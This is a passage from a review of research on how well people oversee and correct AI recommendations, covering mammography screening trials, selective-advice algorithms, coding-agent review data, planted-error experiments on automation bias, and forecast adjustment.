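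Screening the AI group also took much less work. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected*, count 61,248 readings in that group and 109,692 in the other, or about 1.15 and 2.07 per woman.

The improvement presumably came from the scores, the marks and the instruction about the riskiest 1%, since removing a second reader cannot by itself make radiologists find more cancers. The trial introduced all three together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Sánchez adds that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis (detecting cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

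Other screening programmes have divided the work differently. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes the ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which AI replaced one of two radiologists. One radiologist with AI detected 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and AI alone detected 2% fewer. Both results met the trial's standard for being no worse than two radiologists. In a Korean study, where a single radiologist reads each mammogram, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000 women. The review pools these two studies with the Swedish trial but advises against using the combined figure, because the three studies addressed different questions.

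### Recommending only where it helps

A model can also leave every decision to the person and give advice on only some cases. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) describes a 2023 system by Ma and colleagues that uses similar past cases to estimate how likely the person is to be right on the current one. If the person is more likely to be right than the model, the system either withholds its recommendation or shows it only after the person has answered, which is a form of cognitive forcing.

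In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess tested selective advice in an online hiring game. Each of 1,083 participants made 25 hiring decisions. Participants knew whether an applicant wanted a job in engineering, sales or communications, while the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type, labelled A to E. All the engineering applicants were good hires, as were 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants. Perfect use of either the job type or the personality type gave the right decision 76% of the time.

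The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four algorithms or to no advice.

| Algorithm | Type A | Types B and C | Type D | Type E | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | – | – | – | 69.5% |
| Predictive | Don't hire | Hire | Hire | Hire | 76.2% |
| Predictive, with gaps | Don't hire | – | Hire | Hire | 78.8% |
| Complementary | Don't hire | Hire | Hire | Don't hire | 81.6% |
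| Complementary, with gaps | Don't hire | – | Hire | Don't hire | 80.1% |

The predictive algorithm gave the advice that would be most accurate if people simply followed it. The complementary algorithm assumed that participants would hire every engineer whatever it recommended, so it gave the best advice for the other two jobs. It therefore recommended against type E applicants even though some of them were engineers and good hires. Participants often overrode it for those engineers, and with its help they did better than they or the algorithm could alone.

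Tailoring advice to cases people could not judge for themselves contributed more to the best result than withholding advice did. Withholding advice raised the score by 2.6 points with the predictive algorithm, but with the complementary algorithm, the scores with and without withholding were statistically indistinguishable.

McLaughlin and Spiess explain the results by splitting the expected loss into two parts. The first is the loss if people follow every recommendation and otherwise decide as they would have without the algorithm. The second is the change in that loss due to how people actually respond. A standard deferral rule minimises only the first part, but an algorithm that leaves some obvious errors for people to override can increase the first part yet reduce the total loss.

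The researchers could design the complementary algorithm because they had invented the applicants and knew exactly what the algorithm and the participants could each see. They also showed participants how job and personality type determined who was a good hire. An employer would have to estimate all this, including when managers ignore advice. Even in the game, 376 of the 961 people who received advice got at least one question wrong about how their algorithm worked, and among them the differences between algorithms were mostly insignificant.

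### Showing evidence

A recommendation reduces a whole file to a word or a number, so a manager who knows something the model doesn't cannot tell which of the facts behind the recommendation still apply. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, analyse software that instead picks a few facts from a long file and leaves the decision to the reader.

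Which facts the software should show depends on how people interpret them. A naive reader assumes the rest of the file contains what usually accompanies those facts. A sophisticated reader also considers why the software chose them. For example, if it highlights whatever is most unusual, this reader can infer that everything else is fairly ordinary.

Software designed for sophisticated readers can use its choice of which facts to show as a code. For example, it might show an applicant's postcode when the file is good and the telephone number when it is bad. A reader who knew the code could tell whether the file was good, but a naive reader would learn almost nothing. Guo and Spiess prove that a method that is ideal for sophisticated readers can do arbitrarily badly with naive ones. Finding that ideal method is also NP-hard, meaning no known procedure solves large cases efficiently. Designing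 for naive readers is manageable if the number of facts is fixed, and sophisticated readers do at least as well with the result. Guo and Spiess therefore recommend designing for naive readers.

They tested this with simulated readers and survey data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St Paul. Choosing up to ten facts to suit each home cut the loss by more than half compared with showing the same facts for every home. It also did better than showing all 43 facts other than the price, because some true facts mislead a reader about an unusual home. But the software in their model has all the information that determines the right answer, so it can choose facts that lead the reader to it. A lender's software would have less to guide its choice, because whether an applicant will repay is not yet known.

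Courts in Los Angeles have helped design a tool that combines evidence with recommendations. When someone sued over a debt does not respond, the court can rule for the company that sued, which is called a default judgment. Staff first check that the papers meet the legal requirements, but they have about four minutes for a file that averages 55 pages. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 default judgments that the court had granted. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment and another 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the sum awarded.

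Their tool uses language models to check seven requirements. For each one, it finds relevant passages in the file, then writes a recommendation that cites them, so the reviewer can open the original document at the highlighted lines. In a controlled study with 66 law students, those who used the tool were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement than those who worked alone, and 25.9% faster.

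Worledge and colleagues call the test conservative because the students had more time and resources than court staff. The benefit in court could well be larger, since hurried reviewers miss more on their own. But a reviewer with four minutes per case may accept the recommendation without opening the citations, and the study could not show how often this would happen.

### Asking the person for an input

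In another arrangement, the model makes the decision but can first ask the person for information. *Should I stay or should I show?* (Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called Learning to Ask, for a model that can ask only a limited number of questions. The model asks when the answer would reduce its expected error by more than a set amount. For example, a lender's model would ask the loan officer to explain variation in an applicant's income only if the explanation could reduce that error enough.

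Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Round Human–AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, let the person begin with a list of possible answers. A doctor might propose three diagnoses, and the model would return a revised list. If H is the doctor's list, C the revised list and Y the correct diagnosis, the model must satisfy two conditions:

P(Y ∉ C | Y ∈ H) ≤ ε and P(Y ∈ C | Y ∉ H) ≥ 1 − δ.

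The parameter ε limits how often the model removes a correct diagnosis from the doctor's list, and δ limits how often it fails to add the correct diagnosis when the doctor has left it out. These limits correspond to the false-correction rate and the catch rate, except that here the model corrects the person. With ε at 5% and δ at 40%, if the doctor's list contains the correct diagnosis in 80% of cases, the revised list will contain it in at least 88%. A list of every known disease would satisfy both limits, so the method looks for the shortest list that does.

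Noorani and colleagues extend this to conversations in which both sides revise their lists several times. The software adjusts its thresholds after each case, and the guarantee holds over many cases no matter how the person behaves. In tests with simulated doctors and with online workers solving picture puzzles, error rates stayed at the chosen levels. The method requires someone to learn the correct answer after every case. A biopsy may supply that answer, but a lender never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

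### Letting review thin out

An organisation can also start with full review and reduce it as the model builds a track record. Suppose an AI system prescribes acne treatments from a short list. A physician might approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then check a weekly sample.

A short record without errors rules out only fairly high error rates. If a physician finds no errors in the first 100 cases, the true rate could still be about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 500 cases without errors, that upper limit falls to 0.6%. Both figures double if the physician notices only half of the errors. Checking only a sample also delays the discovery of new problems. If one prescription in 100 were wrong and the physician checked 20 a week, the chance of a wrong one appearing in a given week's sample would be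 only 18%.

People who use coding agents reduce their own review over time without following a set schedule. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code run with no manual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that they had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. The interruptions show that experienced users were paying some attention, but these data don't measure how many errors they missed.

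Most corrections come after the coding agent has stopped. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns but objected to the agent's output in 45.7%, often by correcting it or reporting that something had failed. Of the code that agents wrote, 59.4% ended up in a commit, which is a saved version of the project. Users decided not to keep most of the rest.

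Users kept more of the agent's code, 65.0%, in sessions where it wrote nearly everything they committed. Baumann and colleagues note that the agent may have written better code in these sessions or the users may have checked it less. The vulnerability counts support the second explanation, since code from these sessions introduced about 3.8 times as many vulnerabilities per line as code that people wrote themselves, and 3.2 times as many as code they wrote jointly with an agent. Some of that difference may come from the kinds of projects people hand over entirely.

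Developers may not notice how much correcting they do. *Evolving with AI* (2026) compares activity logs with survey answers. Deletions rose by about 102 a month among developers who used AI tools and by 7.6 among those who did not. Yet half of the people surveyed thought AI had not changed how often they edited their code.

### Which tasks gain and which lose

Reviews of many experiments report less favourable results than the Swedish trial. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* cites a 2021 review by Hemmer and colleagues of 53 articles that measured people alone, an algorithm alone and the two together. The combination did best in 16 of them.

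In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 studies. Guo and Spiess report that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) adds that the combination did better than the person alone when the person was stronger, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. The meta-analysis also found losses on decision-making tasks and larger gains on content-creation tasks. Models have improved a great deal since those experiments, so the AI is now stronger than the person on more tasks.

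Medical Economics was reporting on an essay in the medical journal JAMA that also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone. The essay concludes that once AI consistently outperforms physicians at a task, having them correct it will probably make care worse. Two of its four authors have business interests in medical AI, and the essay acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulated cases. Such cases give physicians little chance to use what they would learn from a real patient.

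The reviews and the Swedish trial are compatible because they make different comparisons. The trial compared radiologists who had AI support with radiologists who did not. The reviews test for complementarity, which is harder to achieve because the human and the AI together must outperform either one alone. A hospital that must keep a doctor in charge needs the trial's comparison, while one that could let the software decide alone needs the comparison in the reviews.

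Sánchez finds that software clearly improves people's performance in tasks where it points to something specific. In a trial with 685 patients, software that flagged suspicious tissue during colonoscopy raised the share of examinations in which doctors found precancerous growths from 40.4% to 54.8%. In another, with 1,058 patients, the share rose from 20.3% to 29.1%. Open-ended diagnosis did not show the same benefit. In the one randomised trial Sánchez found, physicians scored 76% on written cases with access to the language model GPT-4 and 74% without it, although the model alone scored 92%.

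One likely reason is that some outputs take more effort to check than others. A doctor can look at a marked spot in seconds, but may have to work through a complicated case again to check a proposed diagnosis. The default-judgment study fits this explanation. Its largest gains, up to 62% fewer errors and 34% less time, came on requirements that required a long search through the documents, where the tool could take the reviewer straight to the relevant line.

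## Experiments in which the model is wrong

To measure how many of a model's errors people correct, researchers must know which outputs are wrong, and the simplest way is to plant the errors. In the usual experiment, people review a series of cases with advice they believe comes from an AI system. The researchers have written or edited the advice so that some of it is wrong, and they count how many wrong answers people leave uncorrected. Anthropic's test with dangerous coding commands worked this way.

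This design gives the catch rate directly. It also gives the false-correction rate if the researchers report how people responded to correct advice. To find out whether the advice did harm, researchers also need to know how people perform without it.

### Planted errors in mammograms

In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. A fictitious AI product suggested a rating for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were correct, to establish its credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

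Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, at 82.3% and 45.5%, but still misjudged most mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. The gap between results with right and wrong suggestions includes the benefit of right advice as well as the harm of wrong advice, so it overstates the harm.

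Sánchez describes a smaller study that directly measured the harm from omission errors. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI failed to flag, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The researchers deliberately included many such failures, so the figures do not show how often this happens in a clinic.

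### A system that stops working

A deployed system can also deteriorate after months of reliable service, through a technical fault or a change in the data it receives. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues simulated such a decline in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026). Thirty physicians and 18 final-year medical students classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The instructions gave the AI's validation accuracy as 96%.

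The AI was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with a visual display from a different recording, as an extra sign of malfunction.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. At first they did worse than the AI. Later they did better than it, but worse than participants who had classified the same recordings without it. The accuracy of the unaided participants did not decline significantly, so harder recordings do not explain the fall.

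The AI was wrong about every recording in the last block, so the 58% override rate there is also the catch rate. Yet only 12.5% of participants mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and 37.5% did so when asked directly whether the system had changed.

Following the AI was reasonable for anyone who believed the 96% accuracy figure, but continuing to believe it was a mistake. If a doctor working alone classifies 75% of heart sounds correctly, and the doctor's errors are independent of the AI's, then an AI with 96% accuracy is right in eight out of nine disagreements.

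However, the doctor had little evidence to judge by. With the same assumed skill, they would disagree with the AI on about three of the first ten recordings, four or five of the second ten, five of the third and seven or eight of the last. A doctor unsure of their own judgment could easily blame themselves for the extra disagreements. Participants' confidence in their own judgment did fall, even before they saw the AI's advice on a recording, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI.

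A hospital that pooled several hundred recordings from many doctors would easily notice disagreement rising from 30% to 45%. Schlicker and colleagues therefore recommend that hospitals and developers share the monitoring. Sánchez gives the real example of a sepsis warning system that hundreds of American hospitals had installed before anyone evaluated it independently. The evaluation found that the system missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians had seen the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not see the overall error rate.

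### Why answering first did not help

Schlicker and colleagues also tested cognitive forcing, in which reviewers commit to their own answer before seeing the model's. Half the participants did this, and the other half saw the model's recommendation first.

There were good reasons to expect doctors to rely less on the model if they answered before seeing its recommendation. A recommendation that arrives first can act as an anchor, so that the doctor looks for signs that confirm it. A doctor who answers first must examine the evidence, and can then treat the recommendation as a second opinion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had reported in 2021 that such techniques can reduce overreliance on AI.

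In this experiment, answering first did not improve performance overall. In the last block, where it should have helped most, participants who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's recommendation first. That difference is only about one recording per person, so it is better evidence that answering first didn't help than that it hurt.

Cognitive forcing may have failed because it addresses only the weak form of automation bias, in which people never look at the contrary evidence. These participants had already listened to the recording and entered a judgement, but some then gave up a correct answer because the AI disagreed. To keep their answer, they needed a reason to trust themselves over a system with a reported accuracy of 96%.

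The clinicians in the seven data sets that Campagner and colleagues analysed also answered before seeing the model's diagnosis, and their catch rates ranged from 29% to 86%. Committing to an answer first does not guarantee that people will defend it. Schlicker and colleagues still think the technique might help preserve diagnostic skill, though it takes extra time.

### Whether the label "AI" matters

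People who accept a wrong answer from an AI might also accept it from a colleague. To separate these two kinds of deference, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (*Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, 2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a grade of 5 out of 10. Half of them, chosen at random, believed that a colleague had given the grade, and the rest believed that an algorithm had.

The model's grade was always wrong, and teachers could see why from a checklist that marked each of the student's five answers as correct or incorrect. In the harsh version, four answers were correct, so the fair grade was 8, and in the lenient version, one was correct, so the fair grade was 2. Each teacher then gave a grade, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

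| Version | Fair grade | Average distance, "colleague" label | Average distance, "algorithm" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label widened the gap in the harsh version by 0.30 points, or 22%. The difference in the lenient version was not statistically significant. The effect in the harsh version seemed larger among younger teachers and those with more education or more confidence with technology, but the comparisons between groups were too imprecise to settle this.

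Leaving the 5 unchanged would have produced a gap of 3 points, so even teachers who thought a colleague had graded the work left almost half of that gap in place, despite the checklist. The AI label added to this already substantial failure to correct, but its effect was smaller.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that a harsh grade makes an algorithm look competent. In their statistical analysis, perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the label's effect. But teachers rated the human grader as more able in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The teachers also gave these ratings after choosing their grades, so they may have been justifying the grades they had already chosen.

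Other experiments found less difference between the effects of human and AI advice. Sánchez cites one in which the same wrong advice impaired physicians' diagnoses about equally whether it came from an AI or a human expert. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) found no significant difference between the two kinds of advice, either among 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point or among 702 members of the public.

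Participants in that study identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice and could then change their answer. The study mainly compared the cadets with members of the public, all of whom were young and had attended university. When the AI's advice on an easier aircraft was wrong, cadets switched to it in an estimated 8.3% of trials and the public in 18.2%. The two groups failed to switch to correct advice about equally often, although some participants may have been confident in their first answer.

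Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the cadets' lower rate, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Skill at the task may also explain it. In practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly and the public 52%, which is close to guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The analysis adjusts for practice scores, but five practice aircraft give only a rough measure of skill. Another difference is that the public took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets, when most people had less experience with AI.

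### Effort and the kind of error

Overriding a model can also take more work than accepting its output, as when a reviewer who rejects a figure has to find the right one. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of that extra work in *Bias in the Loop*, with 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it. All the workers marked the figures as right or wrong, and a random half also had to enter the correct value for any figure they marked as wrong.

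Workers who had to enter a value made fewer corrections. They left more errors uncorrected but also changed fewer correct figures to wrong ones, so accuracy was similar, at 68% with the extra step and 66% without it. A fuller statistical analysis found no difference. The used-car experiment showed the same pattern, so an organisation that makes overriding the model more work should expect both effects.

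The kind of error made a much larger difference. Workers caught 82% of figures with a mistyped digit and about 77% of those copied from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of errors that could be spotted only by someone who understood the accounting rules. In one table, the figure was right but looked wrong to anyone who did not know those rules, and only 21% of workers accepted it. A prize for the most accurate workers had no consistent effect, perhaps because being motivated did not help workers who did not know the rules.

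Workers with a negative view of AI were more accurate than those with a positive view. However, four of the seven scored figures were wrong, which favoured suspicious workers. Someone who rejected all seven would have scored 57%. The sceptics also rejected more of the correct figures, which would have lowered their accuracy more if the AI had been right most of the time.

### Better models and less attention

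An accurate model gives its reviewer less reason to check. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models this with a recruiter who sees an AI's assessment of a candidate and can accept it or examine the application. Examining the application always reveals the right decision but takes an amount of effort, C, measured as a fraction of the value of a right decision. The recruiter examines the application only when the chance that the candidate is good, given the AI's assessment, is between C and 1 − C.

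A more accurate AI leaves fewer candidates in that uncertain range. The table applies the formulas to a case where half the candidates are good and C is 0.2.

| AI alone is right | Applications the recruiter examines | Final decisions that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 90% | 98.6% |
| 75% | 60% | 96.0% |
| 82% | 39% | 95.7% |
| 94% | 12% | 97.8% |

As the AI's accuracy rises from 65% to 82%, the accuracy of the final decisions falls because the recruiter examines far fewer applications. Above 82%, the AI is accurate enough to make up for the recruiter's reduced effort. The recruiter is behaving sensibly throughout, because they value the time saved more than avoiding the extra mistakes, though their employer may not.

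Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 applications for a software job. The applicants' details came from an international survey that had tested their mathematical ability, which gave an objective measure of who was best. Each recruiter was randomly assigned a perfect AI, a good one, a weaker one or none, and knew which kind they had.

Recruiters with the better AI made less accurate assessments than those with the weaker one. They spent less time on each application and more often chose the candidate the AI recommended. The effect came mainly from experienced recruiters, who improved on the weaker AI's advice.

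Other results give partial support. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. But when Beck and colleagues made the first three AI figures either all right or all wrong, workers handled the next seven in much the same way in both cases.

One possible explanation is that people respond more to what they hear about a system than to what they see it do. Dell'Acqua's recruiters knew how good their AI was, while the online workers had to infer it from three examples. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6% when testing was still under way. The description was their only clue to how good the adviser was, because the researchers had made the advice right or wrong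 at random. But the public paid little attention to the same descriptions.

### Training and warnings for users of language models

A language model's wrong diagnosis comes with fluent reasoning, which might make it more persuasive than a label alone. Training is an obvious remedy. In a trial by Qazi and colleagues, which Sánchez summarises, all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six written cases and could choose to consult a language model's suggestions. For half of the physicians, selected at random, the suggestions contained serious errors in three of the cases.

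The physicians who received the wrong suggestions reasoned less accurately even though they had taken the course. The course may still have helped, but the trial can't show whether it did because it had no untrained physicians for comparison.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial in which 72 physicians with AI training reviewed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. In three cases, the recommendations contained deliberate errors. As warnings, half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light with an accuracy score averaged from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

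This is the most encouraging result for any remedy here, although the traffic light was more than a "nudge" because it gave physicians new information about the particular case, which answering first does not do. A physician who doubts a recommendation has better grounds for rejecting it if the output of three other models also casts doubt on it. The traffic light would not help where all four models make the same mistake. Errors written by researchers may be easier for other models to detect than the errors that models tend to share. The trial also combined the benchmark figure with the traffic light, so it cannot show which of them helped.

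### Explanations

Another common remedy is to show people something about how the model works. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 members of the American public who acted as a parole board. Each made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI's recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias.

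The charts did not significantly reduce reliance on the AI. Participants agreed with 58.9% of its recommendations without the charts and 56.6% with them, and they were right about 60% of the time in all three conditions. They also found the version with charts harder to use.

This was a hard test for explanations because the recommendations were right only half the time. The researchers also generated the charts at random, so reviewers couldn't use a chart to tell whether a recommendation was right. To be useful, an explanation would have to give the reviewer something to check.

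Daish and colleagues report more success with fairness. The average gap between a participant's accuracy on Black and white candidates was 27 points when participants decided alone, 17 with the AI and 11 with the charts. But they measured the size of each participant's gap regardless of its direction, and chance alone produces larger gaps when there are fewer decisions. An unbiased participant who is right 60% of the time would show an average gap of about 27 points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32.

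The researchers say that the unequal numbers of decisions had no significant effect in a simulation before the study. But the results are too close to what chance would produce to show that the charts reduced bias. To test whether they did, researchers would need to give participants the same number of decisions in each condition.

### When people reject bad advice

Intensive-care doctors did much better in a realistic simulation reported in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025). Each of 38 doctors treated six simulated patients with sepsis, in a room with a mannequin, working monitors and a researcher playing the nurse. The doctors chose doses of two treatments, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change the doses they had chosen. The researchers also asked whether the doctors would stop a machine that was about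 to give the AI's recommended doses automatically.

The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting cases in which they asked for a senior opinion. The nurse then followed a script and tried three times to persuade each doctor to accept one unsafe recommendation. Only two doctors did.

Several features made these errors easier to reject. The unsafe doses were extreme, such as a large increase in a drug that raises blood pressure for a patient whose pressure was already high. The doctors also knew that nobody had tested the AI on new patients, whereas Schlicker's participants had an impressive accuracy figure for their AI. Both groups included people who answered before seeing the AI's advice, so answering first cannot alone explain the difference.

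Eye-tracking glasses worked for half the doctors. Those doctors glanced at the AI's screen 37% more often when its advice was unsafe, but they did not look more at its explanations or return more often to the patient's chart and monitor. They seem to have recognised the doses as wrong from what they already knew.

The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones, a ratio of 2.9. If stopping a safe recommendation did as much harm as missing an unsafe one, review would help only if more than about a quarter of recommendations were unsafe. In intensive care the harms are far from equal, because a missed unsafe dose could kill the patient, while stopping a safe dose may only mean that the doctor's own dose is used instead.

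*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) found a similar ratio among less vigilant participants. In this online study, 59 nurses and 9 physicians reviewed 21 written cases, in which 11 of the AI's recommendations were wrong. Participants rejected 50% of the wrong recommendations and 16% of the right ones. The researchers counted missing answers as rejections, which makes both rates slightly too high.

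Participants' decisions were right 66% of the time, against 48% for the AI. If the AI had been wrong in only 5% of cases and participants had rejected right and wrong recommendations at the same rates as before, their accuracy would have been about 82%, below the AI's 95%. Participants reported less trust in wrong recommendations than in right ones, but still accepted half of the wrong ones.

### What planted errors cannot show

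Most of these experiments contain far more errors than a working system would.

| Experiment | Share of outputs that were wrong |
|---|---|
| Goulas and colleagues | 100% |
| Beck and colleagues, scored figures | 57% |
| Choudhury and colleagues | 52% |
| Schlicker and colleagues, all 40 recordings | 50% |
| Qazi and colleagues, group with errors | 50% |
| Festor and colleagues | 33% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, after the first ten mammograms | 30% |

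Researchers use high error rates for a practical reason. If 1 output in 100 were wrong, a radiologist would have to read 1,200 mammograms to encounter 12 errors. But the high rate makes the results hard to apply outside the experiment. Frequent errors can put people on their guard, in which case they would catch a smaller share of errors in ordinary work. Frequent errors also make deference look worse than it is, since someone who usually follows a system that is right 99% of the time will usually be right.

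Catch rates also depend on which errors the researchers choose to plant. The online workers caught 82% of one kind and 31% of another in the same experiment. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their extreme doses may have produced an unusually high catch rate. A single figure for how often people catch AI errors therefore means little without a description of the errors.

Nobody suffers if a participant in these studies is wrong. The cadets, for example, earned very little course credit for taking part, and nobody would have held them responsible for a misidentified aircraft. Real consequences might make people more careful, but the prospect of blame can also discourage them from contradicting a system, as McLaughlin and Spiess's model of personal penalties predicts.

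The tasks also exclude much of the information a reviewer could contribute. Schlicker's participants had a recording, a visual display and a few details about the patient, but could not examine or question anyone. Some of the Greek teachers objected that real grading takes account of a pupil's illness, learning difficulties or family circumstances, none of which appeared in the exercise. These experiments therefore mostly test whether people can spot errors using information the model also had, and give them few opportunities to correct it using information it lacked.

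Finally, participants use the system only briefly. Each doctor in the intensive-care simulation took part for about an hour, and each teacher reviewed a single AI or human grade. Longer use could reduce attention, as it seemed to among Anthropic's testers, who refused fewer dangerous commands as the session went on. It could also teach people where a system goes wrong. Dell'Acqua's recruiters with the weaker AI got better at working with it over 44 applications.

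## Experiments on how people adjust a model's numbers

People can adjust a forecast by any amount, so researchers can measure how much a model's output influences them, as well as whether they follow it. In forecasting experiments, researchers can also easily give people a fact that the model lacks, such as an upcoming sales promotion. Most of the experiments with planted errors did not do this.

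### Weight on advice

In the standard procedure, a participant makes a first estimate, sees the model's, and then gives a final one. Weight on advice is the share of the gap that the participant closes:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's estimate − first estimate).

A planner who first expects sales of 120 units, sees a forecast of 100 and settles on 110 has given the forecast a weight of 0.5. The weight would be 0 if the planner had kept 120, and 1 if the planner had adopted 100.

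The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the model's, and unstable when the two are close. For example, someone who moves from 101 to 99 after seeing 100 gets a weight of 2. It also requires asking participants for a first estimate, which is a form of cognitive forcing and may change the behaviour being measured. When participants see the model's forecast from the start, researchers can only report how far the final answers are from it.

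A weight also measures how far someone moved, but not whether the move was wise. A weight of 0.5 is too low for a planner who knows nothing that a good model doesn't, but it may be much too high for one who knows about a promotion the model doesn't account for.

### One weight for every product

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, propose that people tend to give a model's numbers the same weight for every product, although it would be sensible to vary the weight depending on what they know about each one. They call this habit naive advice weighting.

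Suppose that demand depends on public facts, which the model and the person both see, and private facts, which only the person sees. The model's forecast, a, is the best one available from the public facts. The private facts change demand by t, so the right forecast is a + t. The person's own estimate, made from all the facts together, is h. Someone who weights advice naively forecasts

w·a + (1 − w)·h,

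where w is the weight on the model and stays the same for every product. The ideal reviewer described earlier would instead follow the model wherever t is zero and depart from it by t everywhere else.

In a hypothetical example, a model forecasts sales of 100 units for each of two products, and the planner's own estimate for each is 120. The planner has no private information about the first product, and the correct forecast is 100. The second product will be on promotion, which is not in the model's inputs, and the correct forecast is 140. The table shows the results of using different constant weights.

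| Weight on the model | Forecast for both products | Error, no promotion | Error, promotion | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.75 | 105 | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 110 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| 0 | 120 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

With equal weighting, the planner corrects too much on the first product and too little on the second. Seen alone, the first forecast would look like algorithm aversion and the second like automation bias, but the planner used the same weighting for both. Urging the planner to trust the model more, or to trust it less, would only move error from one product to the other and leave the total at 40.

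A planner who knows about the promotion might still estimate only 120 units if they misread the sales history, expecting 80 in an ordinary month and adding 40 for the promotion. Adding the 40 to the model's 100 gives the right answer, 140, which no average of 100 and 120 can reach. An equal average keeps half of the planner's misreading and loses half of the 40 units added for the promotion. On the scale above, an answer of 140 has a weight on advice of −1, because the planner has moved from 120 away from the model's number. Researchers often drop negative weights or count them as 0, so the best possible response would be left out or recorded as ignoring the model.

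Averaging a model's estimate with a person's can reduce error. If the model is typically off by 10 units and the person by 20, and their errors are unrelated, a weight of 0.8 on the model and 0.2 on the person lowers the typical error to about 9 units. The problem is using the same weight for every product when the person's estimate adds new information about some products and only noise about others.

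Balakrishnan and colleagues tested whether people give an algorithm's predictions a constant weight. In an online experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products with the algorithm's predictions to help them. They tended to do so, following the algorithm too closely when their private information was valuable and not closely enough when it wasn't. This raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

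### Telling people what the model can see

Planners can vary the weight sensibly only if they know which facts the model already uses. In a second experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues tested feature transparency, which means telling people which variables an algorithm uses, without necessarily explaining how it works. Participants became better at judging when and how to depart from the algorithm, and prediction error fell by 25%.

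The remedy takes little effort because it helps a planner judge the particular case. If "promotion" isn't on the list of the model's inputs, the planner knows to change the forecast for a product on promotion but not for one that isn't. A description of the training data, such as the number of shops and the years of sales it covers, doesn't help the planner distinguish between the two products. It may convince the planner that the model is good or poor in general, but that changes the weight the planner gives the forecasts for every product.

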